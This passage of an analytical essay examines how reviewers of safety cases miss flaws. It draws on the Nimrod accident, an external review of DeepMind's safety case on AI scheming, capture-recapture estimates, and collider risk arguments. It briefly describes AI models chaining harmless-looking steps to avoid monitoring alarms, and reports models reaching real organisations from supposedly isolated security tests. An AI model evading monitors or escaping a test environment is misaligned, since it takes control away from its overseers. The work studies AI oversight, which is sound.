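The Nimrod safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later broke out, but there was no such system there. It also described the ducting as insulated, although the insulation had gaps and some of the ducting had none. An assessor who worked only from the document would have had no reason to doubt either statement, and would have judged the fire risk to be lower because of a system that did not exist. To find the error, somebody had to look at the aircraft or at accurate drawings of it. HSE's assessors do not verify the information in an offshore safety case, so they too would depend on later inspections to find such an error.

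The proponent also usually controls what the challengers see. BAE did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, which made its customers' failure to read the reports much more dangerous. The customers would have discovered the problem much faster if they had asked BAE for that number.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little beyond the published paper, and no description of the tools the model could use, the staff who would use it or the people who would check its work. So they wrote their own description of a typical deployment with eleven components, including the model's instructions, memory and tool access, the monitoring, and the people reviewing its work. DeepMind had tested only one of these components, the language model itself.

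Building this picture led the team to a serious objection to testing the model in isolation, one they might otherwise have missed. Other components could supply some of the abilities that the model lacked on its own. The model might learn a good deal about its circumstances from instructions and stored memories, and the software around it might let it chain together many harmless-looking steps, none of which would set off an alarm. But the team had to guess what Google's real system looked like, and some of the routes to harm they described may not exist there.

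Reviewers who lack access to parts of a safety case miss faults in those parts, which lowers the detection probability. They may also object to a gap that exists only in the published version, which makes them more likely to reject a true claim. Barrett and colleagues ask developers who must keep evidence confidential to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controls.

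Barrett and colleagues describe reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as the closest work to their own. In October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and in March 2026 it published one of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues note that their own engagement with the developer was limited by comparison.

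### Time

A simple model of searching shows why time matters. Suppose a reviewer who can recognise a particular fault has a 10 per cent chance of coming across it in each week of work. The chance of having found it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, after two weeks, about 75 per cent after 13 weeks, and about 94 per cent after 26 weeks. A reviewer who could not recognise the fault would have no chance of finding it, however long they searched. More time therefore helps most when the panel already includes people who can recognise the faults.

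The team that examined DeepMind's safety case spent four person-months on it and still ran short of time. At the end, they went back to the doubts they had listed on first reading and found several significant ones that they had not fully developed. One was that DeepMind had treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part. Another, which directly threatens the first branch of the argument, was that a model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.

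The review also came too late to affect the decision it examined, though it may improve the next safety case. DeepMind's researchers published their case in May 2025 and limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues released their review in April 2026.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies are under intense commercial pressure and will want quick reviews. They suggest that closer contact with DeepMind could have saved time. They might then have rejected the case early because information was missing, and asked for it before doing anything else. Instead, they spent much of their effort reconstructing what DeepMind may already have had.

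A long timetable does not guarantee that challengers will use the time. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, though a competent reader could have found the open hazards in far less. A regulator can better judge whether a review had enough time from the hours challengers spent reading and asking questions than from the project's start and end dates.

### Independence

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE and had the title of independent adviser in the Nimrod review, but it did not read the reports, so its independence had no effect on what the review could find. The review looked sound on an organisation chart because separate parties wrote the safety case, advised on it and accepted it.

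Extra reviewers can make a review worse if each relies on the others. Suppose that one reviewer working alone would catch 60 per cent of faults, but three reviewers sharing the job would each catch only 20 per cent because they expect the other two to be careful. All three would miss a fault 0.8³ of the time, or about 51 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the lone reviewer. Something like this may have happened with the Nimrod. The ministry's team had a manufacturer and an adviser to rely on, and Haddon-Cave wrote that the team "outsourced its thinking".

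Independent organisations can also share an assumption. BAE, QinetiQ and the ministry all believed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. As with the shared blind spot described earlier, approval from another organisation that held this belief would have added little evidence that the aircraft was safe.

Barrett and colleagues each read the case and formed a view before discussing it as a group, partly so that the most confident speaker would not set the agenda. They recommend the same order for judging how serious a risk is and how it might come about. This probably produces a wider range of objections, although they did not compare it with starting from a group discussion.

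All six still relied on the same method, Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, helped to create. Some of the team's criticisms were that DeepMind had not followed its notation conventions. These criticisms are worth making because faulty notation can hide faulty reasoning, but reviewers trained in a different method might have made fewer of them and found other problems.

### Incentives

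A challenger might see a fault and keep quiet about it because they want another contract, or don't want to delay a project that their own managers want finished. Haddon-Cave says that military safety cases tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted. Consultants also made them long, often to justify the invoice, which made them harder to check. He does not claim that anybody at QinetiQ recognised the fire risk and concealed it. The incentives seem to have had their effect before anyone recognised the risk, by giving people little reason to read reports that might cause trouble.

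In terms of the five steps, a reluctant challenger is less likely to raise an objection or pursue it. If a reviewer recognises 90 per cent of faults but reports only half of those, the detection probability is 45 per cent. Training this reviewer to recognise every fault would raise it to only 50 per cent, while protecting them from the consequences of speaking up could raise it to 90 per cent.

Reviewers can also have reasons to find fault. Barrett and colleagues wanted to investigate the value of external review, and a review that found nothing would have been weak evidence of that value. They also tried to show that the system was not safe, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends. This is a good way to raise the detection probability, but it can also lead reviewers to reject more true claims.

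Suppose that a demanding team would reject 95 out of 100 false safety claims and 80 out of 100 true ones, because few developers can yet meet its standard. If a claim had a 90 per cent chance of being true before the review, a rejection would lower that only to about 88 per cent, while an acceptance would raise it to about 97 per cent. A rejection from a team that rejects nearly everybody is therefore weak evidence that a system is dangerous. It may still be a good reason not to deploy the system, since the developer has not given anybody grounds to rely on its claim about severe harm.

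Public criticism also affects the proponent's incentives. Barrett and colleagues worry that their review could discourage companies from publishing safety cases, so they tried to be constructive. If DeepMind stopped publishing, outsiders would lose their access to evidence, and any later outside review would have almost no chance of finding a flaw.

### Reading an argument for safety

A challenger normally begins by reading a document whose authors have already concluded that the system is safe. Leveson has argued that this is itself dangerous. Habli and colleagues report that she thinks safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing. They reject some criticisms of safety cases but consider confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes, a credible risk.

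Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod and other military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who wrote them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He has the same worry about Goal Structuring Notation, because its users start from the conclusion they want. He also warns that large, complicated diagrams give people a false sense of comfort.

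A safety case leads its challengers to spend their time on the hazards and arguments that the proponent chose to include. It can also make a real hazard look as if it has been dealt with. According to the military manual, the false statement about fire suppression on the Nimrod may have discouraged people from thinking harder about fire.

A prior belief that an aircraft is safe can also influence how challengers interpret a warning. In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". If such an incident is four times as likely in an aircraft with a fatal design fault as in one without, somebody who had put the chance of a fault at 20 per cent should now put it at 50 per cent, and would surely investigate. Somebody who had put it at 1 per cent, because the aircraft had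 flown for 30 years, should now put it at about 4 per cent, and might not bother. The second person has reasoned correctly from a bad starting point, so telling reviewers to be more rational would not solve the problem.

Auditors can also adopt the document's terms by checking only whether an organisation does what its safety case prescribes. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence that Major Holden, a former inspector of railways, gave to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Holden complained that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Even a thorough audit of this kind may have almost no chance of finding a hazard that the case treats wrongly.

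Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that people would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety from the start. The ministry does not seem to have adopted the name, since its manual still uses the term "safety case", and Feakins and colleagues say that it considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name alone would probably have done little, because the tick-box attitude that Haddon-Cave described could have survived the change.

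Changing the order of work may do more. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the ways a system could cause harm, judge how serious these are, and identify the weakest parts of the argument before they look at the developer's answers and compare the two. On the Nimrod, a reviewer who began with a drawing of the aircraft and asked where fuel could meet something hot would have found the bay with the duct before reading that a fire suppression system protected it. Following this advice takes little extra work, but the team bases it on one review and has not tested it against the usual order.

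### What anybody has measured

The detection probabilities in these examples are invented, because published measurements of how many flaws reviewers find in safety cases seem to be very rare. According to Habli and colleagues, even the main study of whether safety cases are effective relied entirely on existing literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. People who write safety cases tend to think well of them, but they seldom learn which flaws they missed.

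Habli and colleagues note that hardly anybody has measured other safety activities either. They mention research on detailed procedures for reviewing safety cases, including work on known fallacies in the arguments they contain. Reviewers can use a catalogue of fallacies to decide what to look for, but it does not show how often they find them.

Nobody knows what share of the problems in DeepMind's safety case Barrett and colleagues found in their review, because there is no complete list of those problems. Their first reading uncovered many of the points in the final review. This might mean that a quick look by capable people catches most of what matters, but it might equally mean that their first impressions shaped the slower work that followed.

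Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to carry out the same safety work twice to compare two methods. Measuring reviewers' performance should be easier. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case, give it to several panels, and count how many flaws each panel found. They would also need to include sound cases to see how often the panels objected to them.

Measuring a panel's detection rate precisely takes a discouraging number of planted flaws, though. If a panel caught 18 of 20, its measured rate would be 90 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is above 99 per cent, the panel would have to catch every one of about 300 planted flaws. In the earlier example, the panel needed a detection probability of 0.9991 to reduce the chance of a false claim to 1 in 10,000. To show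 that with the same confidence, it would have to catch more than 3,300 planted flaws and miss none.

Such an experiment would also overstate how well reviewers find flaws, because researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. Panels would probably do worse on flaws nobody had thought of, and the experiment could not measure how much worse.

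## Failure modes that nobody raises

A failure mode can go unraised in a review for several reasons. It may be *known elsewhere*, if only people outside the review know about it. It may be *overlooked*, if nobody has thought of it although existing knowledge would be enough to work it out. Or it may be *beyond current theory*, if nobody could have worked it out because the science needed to describe it does not exist yet.

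### What more discussion can reach

People elsewhere knew about the overridden alarms in the pump review, but the maker and the assessor could have talked for another year without finding out about them. For a failure mode like this, who joins the discussion matters much more than how long it lasts.

A fault that makes a pump restart at the previous patient's rate could go unnoticed. A programmer might know that the pump saves a new rate only when the nurse confirms it, and a nurse might know that colleagues sometimes change the battery before confirming. The fault follows from these two facts, but nobody may have put them together. Discussion is a good way to find such faults, because one person's remark can remind another of a relevant fact.

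The number of combinations grows quickly, though. A hazard log with 60 entries contains 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. At five minutes each, discussing the pairs would take about 150 hours and discussing the groups of three more than 2,800, so reviewers have to choose which combinations to cover.

Reviewers cannot identify a failure mode that is beyond current theory. Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895. A panel of the best doctors and physicists meeting a month later might have guessed that an unknown ray could do unknown harm, but they could not have predicted that repeated exposure could cause cancer years afterwards, because nobody knew how radiation damages cells. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, died of cancer in 1904.

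Reviewers usually cannot tell which of these situations they are in, because in each of them nobody present has an objection.

### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists face a similar problem with their most basic theories. His book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is about *eliminative inference*, in which people list the possible explanations of something, use evidence to reject all but one, and believe the one that is left. His argument runs roughly as follows:

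1. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by rejecting its known rivals.
2. This is a good reason to believe the theory only if they considered all the serious rivals.
3. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence about as well, and that later scientists accepted.
4. Present scientists are probably in the same position.

One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same part in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Darwin's evidence did not rule this out, and later biologists accepted a version of it.

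Many safety cases use eliminative inference. The pump's maker, for example, deals with the listed hazards one at a time and concludes that the pump is safe, which follows only if the list is complete.

Stanford objects to this kind of reasoning only where people have no good reason to think they know all the serious possibilities. A mechanic who wants to know why a car won't start usually has such a reason, because mechanics have been looking into this for a century. The maker of an ordinary pump valve is in a similar position, but the maker of a new kind of machine is not.

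Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- **Better methods.** Michael Devitt argues that scientists have become better at finding alternatives, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Stanford has answered that professional training, peer review and large research grants may make modern scientists more conservative. Hazard analysis has also improved, but analysts who all learned the same method may leave out the same things.
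- **Partial truth.** Anjan Chakravartty and others point out that parts of a theory can survive when scientists replace the whole. Likewise, the maker's work on valves would still be correct if the software had an overlooked fault. But the safety claim says that the pump will not deliver a fatal overdose at all, so a single fault is enough to make it false.
- **Failed searches as evidence.** Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue that when scientists try hard to find an alternative and fail, this can be evidence that few alternatives exist.
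- **Objections to the argument itself.** Moti Mizrahi points out that philosophers also fail to foresee objections. If that is a reason to distrust theories in physics, it is a reason to distrust philosophical arguments too, perhaps including Stanford's.

The argument from failed searches matters most for safety, but an invented example shows its limits. Suppose reviewers of an unfamiliar machine think there is a 50 per cent chance that it has no unlisted fatal failure mode, a 30 per cent chance that it has an overlooked one, and a 20 per cent chance that it has one beyond current theory. They run a search that would find an overlooked one 60 per cent of the time, and find nothing. The chance that the machine has no unlisted fatal failure mode rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2), or about 61 per cent. Even a search certain to find an overlooked one would raise it only to about 71 per cent,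 because it would still miss one beyond current theory.

McCoy (2021) argues that earlier defences of eliminative reasoning relied on too narrow an idea of evidence, and that a broader idea can justify such reasoning. In a safety case, the extra evidence would have to show that the list of hazards is probably complete.

### Ten doubts out of ten

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a way to build safety cases by elimination, now known as *eliminative argumentation*. In *Eliminative Induction*, confidence in a claim depends on how many reasons for doubting it people have identified and eliminated. If they have identified *n* doubts and eliminated *i*, confidence is *i*|*n*. This is read as "*i* out of *n*" and is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

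Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that recorded no user errors. They raise six doubts about it:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review process may have been poor.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The people in the trials may have been unlike the usual users.
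- The conditions may have been unlike normal use.

They treat the first four as eliminated, so confidence is 4|6. This is more useful than a score of 67 per cent because a reader can see that somebody still has to check the choice of users and the conditions of use. Goodenough and colleagues say they care mainly about the doubts that remain.

The term "total confidence" for a score of *n*|*n* is misleading if readers forget that *n* counts only the doubts a team thought of. Suppose three teams study the same pump. A careless team thinks of one doubt and eliminates it, scoring 1|1. A better team thinks of ten and eliminates them all, scoring 10|10. The best team thinks of the same ten and an eleventh, which it cannot eliminate, and scores 10|11. Only the best team falls short of total confidence, because only it knows about the eleventh problem. The other teams' scores would be the same whether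 or not that problem existed.

A team can include among its doubts about a safety claim the doubt that it has missed something. In an example from Goodenough and colleagues, one doubt is that the designers have not identified all the relevant keypad errors. Removing that doubt takes evidence about how well the designers searched, and the team can doubt that evidence too. This could go on forever in principle, but Goodenough and colleagues say that people stop when they find a claim so obvious that no further doubt is credible.

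*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) says in a footnote that nobody will ever identify all the potential doubts, because people may use a system in ways no one imagined. It recommends finding as many as is reasonable and practicable. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), a set of slides, describes an eliminative argument as one that "identifies all sources of doubt", but that can only mean all the sources that somebody has found.

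Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the notation to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, for whom it worked differently. Cohen assumed that each field of science has an established list of circumstances that can upset its theories, with the most important first. To test whether bees can tell colours apart, for example, a researcher also varies the shape and smell of the food source. Each test includes all the earlier ones, and a theory's grade is the last test it passes.

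In Cohen's version, the field's experience determines *n*, so a team cannot improve its score by thinking of fewer doubts. The list can also include problems known elsewhere, but it still omits whatever the field has not discovered. Cohen's grades only rank theories within one field, and Graydon objects to safety researchers doing arithmetic with them. He recommends giving the newer measure a different name and studying whether it is valid.

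### What could show that nothing was overlooked

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a higher standard, that a safety case should be *indefeasible*. It says that a case loses this status when "there may be doubts that we do not know about". No case could meet this standard if it is read literally, because there may always be such doubts.

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives a looser version. A case is indefeasible if there is no new information that would make us withdraw our belief in it or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any". People with little imagination will find the looser standard easier to meet, so developers need evidence that they searched well, which Rushby asks for.

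Rushby distinguishes a list of a program's components from a list of its hazards. If a program has five components, its developers can list all five and be sure that the list is complete. They still have to show that their conclusion about the whole follows from the claims about the components, since an aeroplane with safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings may still be unsafe. For hazards, nobody has a parts list to check against. Rushby wants the developers to state explicitly that their list of hazards is complete and to support this with evidence about the method they used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked before.

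He insists that this "is not a trick", and he has a point. In a looser argument, the developers could say that the system is probably safe if they have controlled the listed hazards, without saying how complete the list is. Stating that the list is complete gives reviewers a definite claim to challenge.

A good method and diligent work make it less likely that analysts overlooked a hazard. They do much less to rule out a hazard that only outsiders know about, unless the method requires analysts to consult those outsiders. Of the three types of evidence, only past performance could reveal much about hazards that current theory doesn't cover, because any accidents they had caused would be in the record.

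But a good record takes a long time to build. If ten similar systems had shown no overlooked fatal hazard, up to 26 per cent of such systems could still have one, at 95 per cent confidence. Fifty systems with the same record would lower that limit to about 6 per cent. These limits assume that the new system resembles the old ones and that any overlooked hazards would have shown themselves by now.

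Civil aviation has one of the best safety records. Rushby wrote in 2020 that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the most demanding level of the industry's standard. He thought this was still true after the two fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes because, as far as anyone knew, the software had done what its requirements specified. The requirements were wrong, but a different standard covers those, so the crashes did not count against the software standard.

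Rushby says that current methods of assurance depend on people being able to know and list the possibilities. Designers of conventional aircraft can keep this true by making conservative choices. This is much harder for a self-driving car, which may rely on machine learning that nobody can read like an ordinary program, on roads where other drivers do unexpected things. He hopes developers can deal with this by gathering some of the evidence while the system is running.

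Bloomfield and Rushby later conceded that nobody can know that a hazard analysis has found everything. They write that an argument over hazards amounts to "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". Bloomfield and colleagues also accept that people may not be fully confident in an indefeasible case, because hazard analysis can never be declared perfect. Requiring indefeasibility gives developers a good reason to keep searching for hazards, but meeting the requirement does not establish that they have found them all. Their software cannot establish this either, since it treats each step as sound until somebody objects.

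### Doubts that people know about

Known doubts are easier to manage. Assurance 2.0 requires developers who accept one as a *residual doubt* to do so deliberately and record the decision. For example, if a system can withstand two faults at once and experience suggests that this is enough, they might accept the possibility of three.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort doubts about a safety claim by the risk they pose. Developers must eliminate or reduce a *significant* doubt. A *minor* one is acceptable by itself, but many could add up to a serious risk, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten might be tolerable and a hundred not. *Negligible* doubts would not matter even together. If each minor doubt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the safety claim false, ten would add at most 1 in 1,000 to the chance that the claim is false, and a hundred would add at most 1 in 100.

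They also show that the chance that the claim is false is no greater than the sum of the residual doubts. But this holds only if the developers have identified every doubt, because the sum counts an overlooked one as zero. Developers could add an entry for whatever they have missed, but they would need some basis for its size. If they thought it had a 2 per cent chance of making the claim false, it would be twenty times as large as ten minor doubts combined.

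### Counting the hazards that two teams missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. Software engineers have used this method, called *capture-recapture*, since the 1990s to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed.

Suppose two teams search separately for hazards in the infusion pump. Team A finds 12 and Team B finds 10, and 6 of the hazards are on both lists.

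| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **Team A missed it** | 4 | ? |

Team B found 6 of Team A's 12 hazards, or half. If Team B is equally good at finding the others, the 10 hazards it found are half of all the hazards, so there are about 20 in total. The general formula is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. Together the teams found 16 hazards, so they probably missed about 4.

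The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Its standard error is about three hazards, so the teams might have missed none or as many as nine or ten. Even so, a regulator would learn more from this estimate than from a log with 16 entries and no indication of how many might be missing.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose the pump has 30 hazards, 10 of which neither team can see. The three known numbers in the table could be the same as before, because those 10 hazards don't affect them. The estimate would still be 20, but the teams would have missed 14 hazards instead of 4.

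The estimate can be badly wrong even without a blind spot. Suppose 10 of the 30 hazards are obvious and each team finds 90 per cent of them, while the other 20 are obscure and each team finds 10 per cent of them. On average, each team finds 11 hazards, and about 8.3 of these are the same. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15, which is half the true number. The teams have found about 14 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed only one, when they had missed about 16. Their findings overlap so much because both teams find most of the obvious hazards.

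Teams that divide the work create the opposite error. If one looks at electronics and the other at nursing, they will find few of the same hazards, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. Both teams should therefore search the whole system, but their backgrounds should differ as much as possible. A separate team writing a counter-case, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, could provide such a second search.

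*Defeater Cards* proposes recording how people discovered each doubt and what expertise they had, because current practice is inconsistent. Capture-recapture would also require a record of everyone who found each doubt independently, which reviewers often discard when they merge duplicate findings.

### The chance that the next problem is new

The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after Irving Good and Alan Turing, uses repeated observations instead of separate teams. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations.

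Suppose testers run the pump 2,000 times under varied conditions and record the kind of behaviour each time. If 8 kinds appeared exactly once, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 8/2,000, or 0.4 per cent. This is because 8 of the 2,000 runs would each have shown a new kind if they had come last, since no other run showed the same behaviour.

Hospitals might use these pumps a thousand times a day, and with a chance of 0.4 per cent they could expect up to about four runs of a new kind on the first day. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new behaviour would be, which could be a harmless flicker of the screen or a fatal overdose.

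Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist, has applied this reasoning to *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. He compares the tester to an ecologist looking for new species. If a tool has run the program on ten million inputs and 50 paths through it were each followed by only one input, the chance that the next input will follow a new path is about 1 in 200,000. Testers can use this estimate to decide when to stop, since it shows how little more of the same testing is likely to find.

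The estimate helps much less if real use differs from the tests, because it covers only what the same kind of testing would find next. If the testers always started with a full battery, a fault that occurs only after a battery change would never appear. With more runs, they would see every other kind of behaviour repeatedly, and the estimate would fall towards zero while the fault remained. A developer who uses either method to estimate the risk from overlooked hazards should usually treat the result as a lower limit.

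### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is an unusual case because people estimated its risk beforehand and, after many flights, estimated the risk of the early flights again. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

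The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia, with all 14 people on board, a rate of about 1 flight in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million, compared with about 39 per cent at a risk of 1 in 100.

Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used decades of flight data to estimate that the risk of losing a shuttle had been about 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights. At a risk of 1 in 10, the chance of losing no more than one was about 27 per cent, so NASA seems to have been somewhat lucky. The managers' estimate had been too low by a factor of about 10,000 for those early flights.

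The Shuttle is weaker evidence about failure modes that nobody can think of. Hot gas leaked past a seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued the night before against launching in the cold. Columbia broke up because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch, and foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights. People knew about both problems, but the launches went ahead. The managers' figure also does not seem to have come from a careful analysis of failure modes, so a more complete list of them might not have changed it.

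In 2026, AI models reached real systems from security tests that their developers believed were isolated. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency) describes this for Anthropic's models, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR) describes it for OpenAI's. Developers and reviewers can easily agree that a test environment is sealed even though nobody has tried to get out of it.

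## When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A maker could list every hazard correctly and still be wrong about how likely one of them is. Its argument might rest on a mistaken theory, a simplification that leaves out something important, or an arithmetic error. For an ordinary risk, a small chance of such a mistake changes little. But when someone claims that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the claimed probability.

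### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford made this point about disasters that could kill billions of people. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*, gives that probability only on condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

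P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Ord and colleagues consider an accepted argument that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. They suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000. In a billion such cases, a million arguments would be flawed, and disaster would follow in a thousand of them. About one more disaster would occur among the 999 million cases with sound arguments. The real risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the accepted figure.

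A better calculation would hardly help. If the experts showed that disaster was impossible provided their argument was sound, the total would fall by only about a tenth of one per cent. The result depends much more on the chance of disaster if the argument fails:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall risk, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is unsound |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
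| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a safety argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the experts thought. That matters when the estimate is 10 per cent, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it could rise by far more.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in three places. A *theory* is general background, such as Newton's mechanics. A *model* applies the theory to a particular case, for instance by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The *calculation* gets a number out of the model. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics can be adequate for an asteroid and useless for an electron. The argument is sound only if all three hold:

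P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

If each of the argument's three stages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the whole argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being unsound.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat passes through rock. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, so a reviewer who checked every line of Kelvin's work could not have objected that he had left it out.

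The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how a model can fail when the theory is adequate. The United States exploded the device at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it produced 15. They counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and treated the lithium-7 as practically inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which released more tritium and more neutrons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were leading experts in a hard science and had obvious reasons to be careful. In setting their range, they allowed for uncertainty within the model but not for a reaction missing from it.

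Calculations go wrong surprisingly often, even when the stakes are high. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Ord and colleagues put the rate of dosing errors in hospitals at 1 to 2 per cent, and cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11 per cent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. They think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

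One estimate of the error rate for whole papers uses retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 articles in a large biomedical database, and a statistical model suggested that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. These figures are a rough guide to a physics argument. They may be too high, because physics may be less prone to error than medicine and some retractions are for misconduct, or too low, because journals do not retract most flawed papers. The example's 1 in 1,000 is therefore plausible, though it may be too low for a long argument.

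### Black holes and strangelets

Physicists have argued several times that particle colliders are safe, and critics have tested the arguments in public. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the European laboratory CERN collides protons, and sometimes lead nuclei, at almost the speed of light. People worried mainly about two things it might create.

A *strangelet* is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter. The other worry was that a microscopic black hole would settle inside the Earth and grow.

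*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law article, recounts how the safety argument about black holes changed twice in ten years. In 1999, physicists reviewing an earlier American collider, the RHIC, calculated that its collisions were far too weak to make a black hole. They called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other physicists showed that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

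CERN commissioned a new study from six scientists, including one of its own. They reported in 2003 that black holes might appear but would evaporate at once through *Hawking radiation*, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 and nobody had observed. In the same year the mathematician Adam Helfer called the assumptions behind the prediction dubious. Then William Unruh, whose work had helped convince physicists that black holes evaporate, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that the matter was still open. Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed his point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

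CERN set up another group, which published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of its five members worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, and Steven Giddings, a physicist in California, had just written the main paper on stable black holes, so the group was partly relying on one member's own work. A committee of CERN's scientific advisers then vetted the report.

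Johnson objects that physicists presented each argument as beyond doubt and quietly abandoned it when somebody found a weakness. He is right about the tone, since the 2003 and 2008 groups both wrote that there was no conceivable danger. But Ellis and colleagues kept the evaporation argument and added another that would still work if black holes did not evaporate. Adding a second argument is a sensible response to doubts about the first, though it fits poorly with having called the first conclusive.

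### Cosmic rays and dense stars

Some cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, carry more energy than anything in the LHC. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth. The Earth has survived these collisions, which are equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about a hundred thousand times.

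The comparison with cosmic rays has a gap, though. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision makes moves at high speed and may pass through the planet. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, close this gap in stages:

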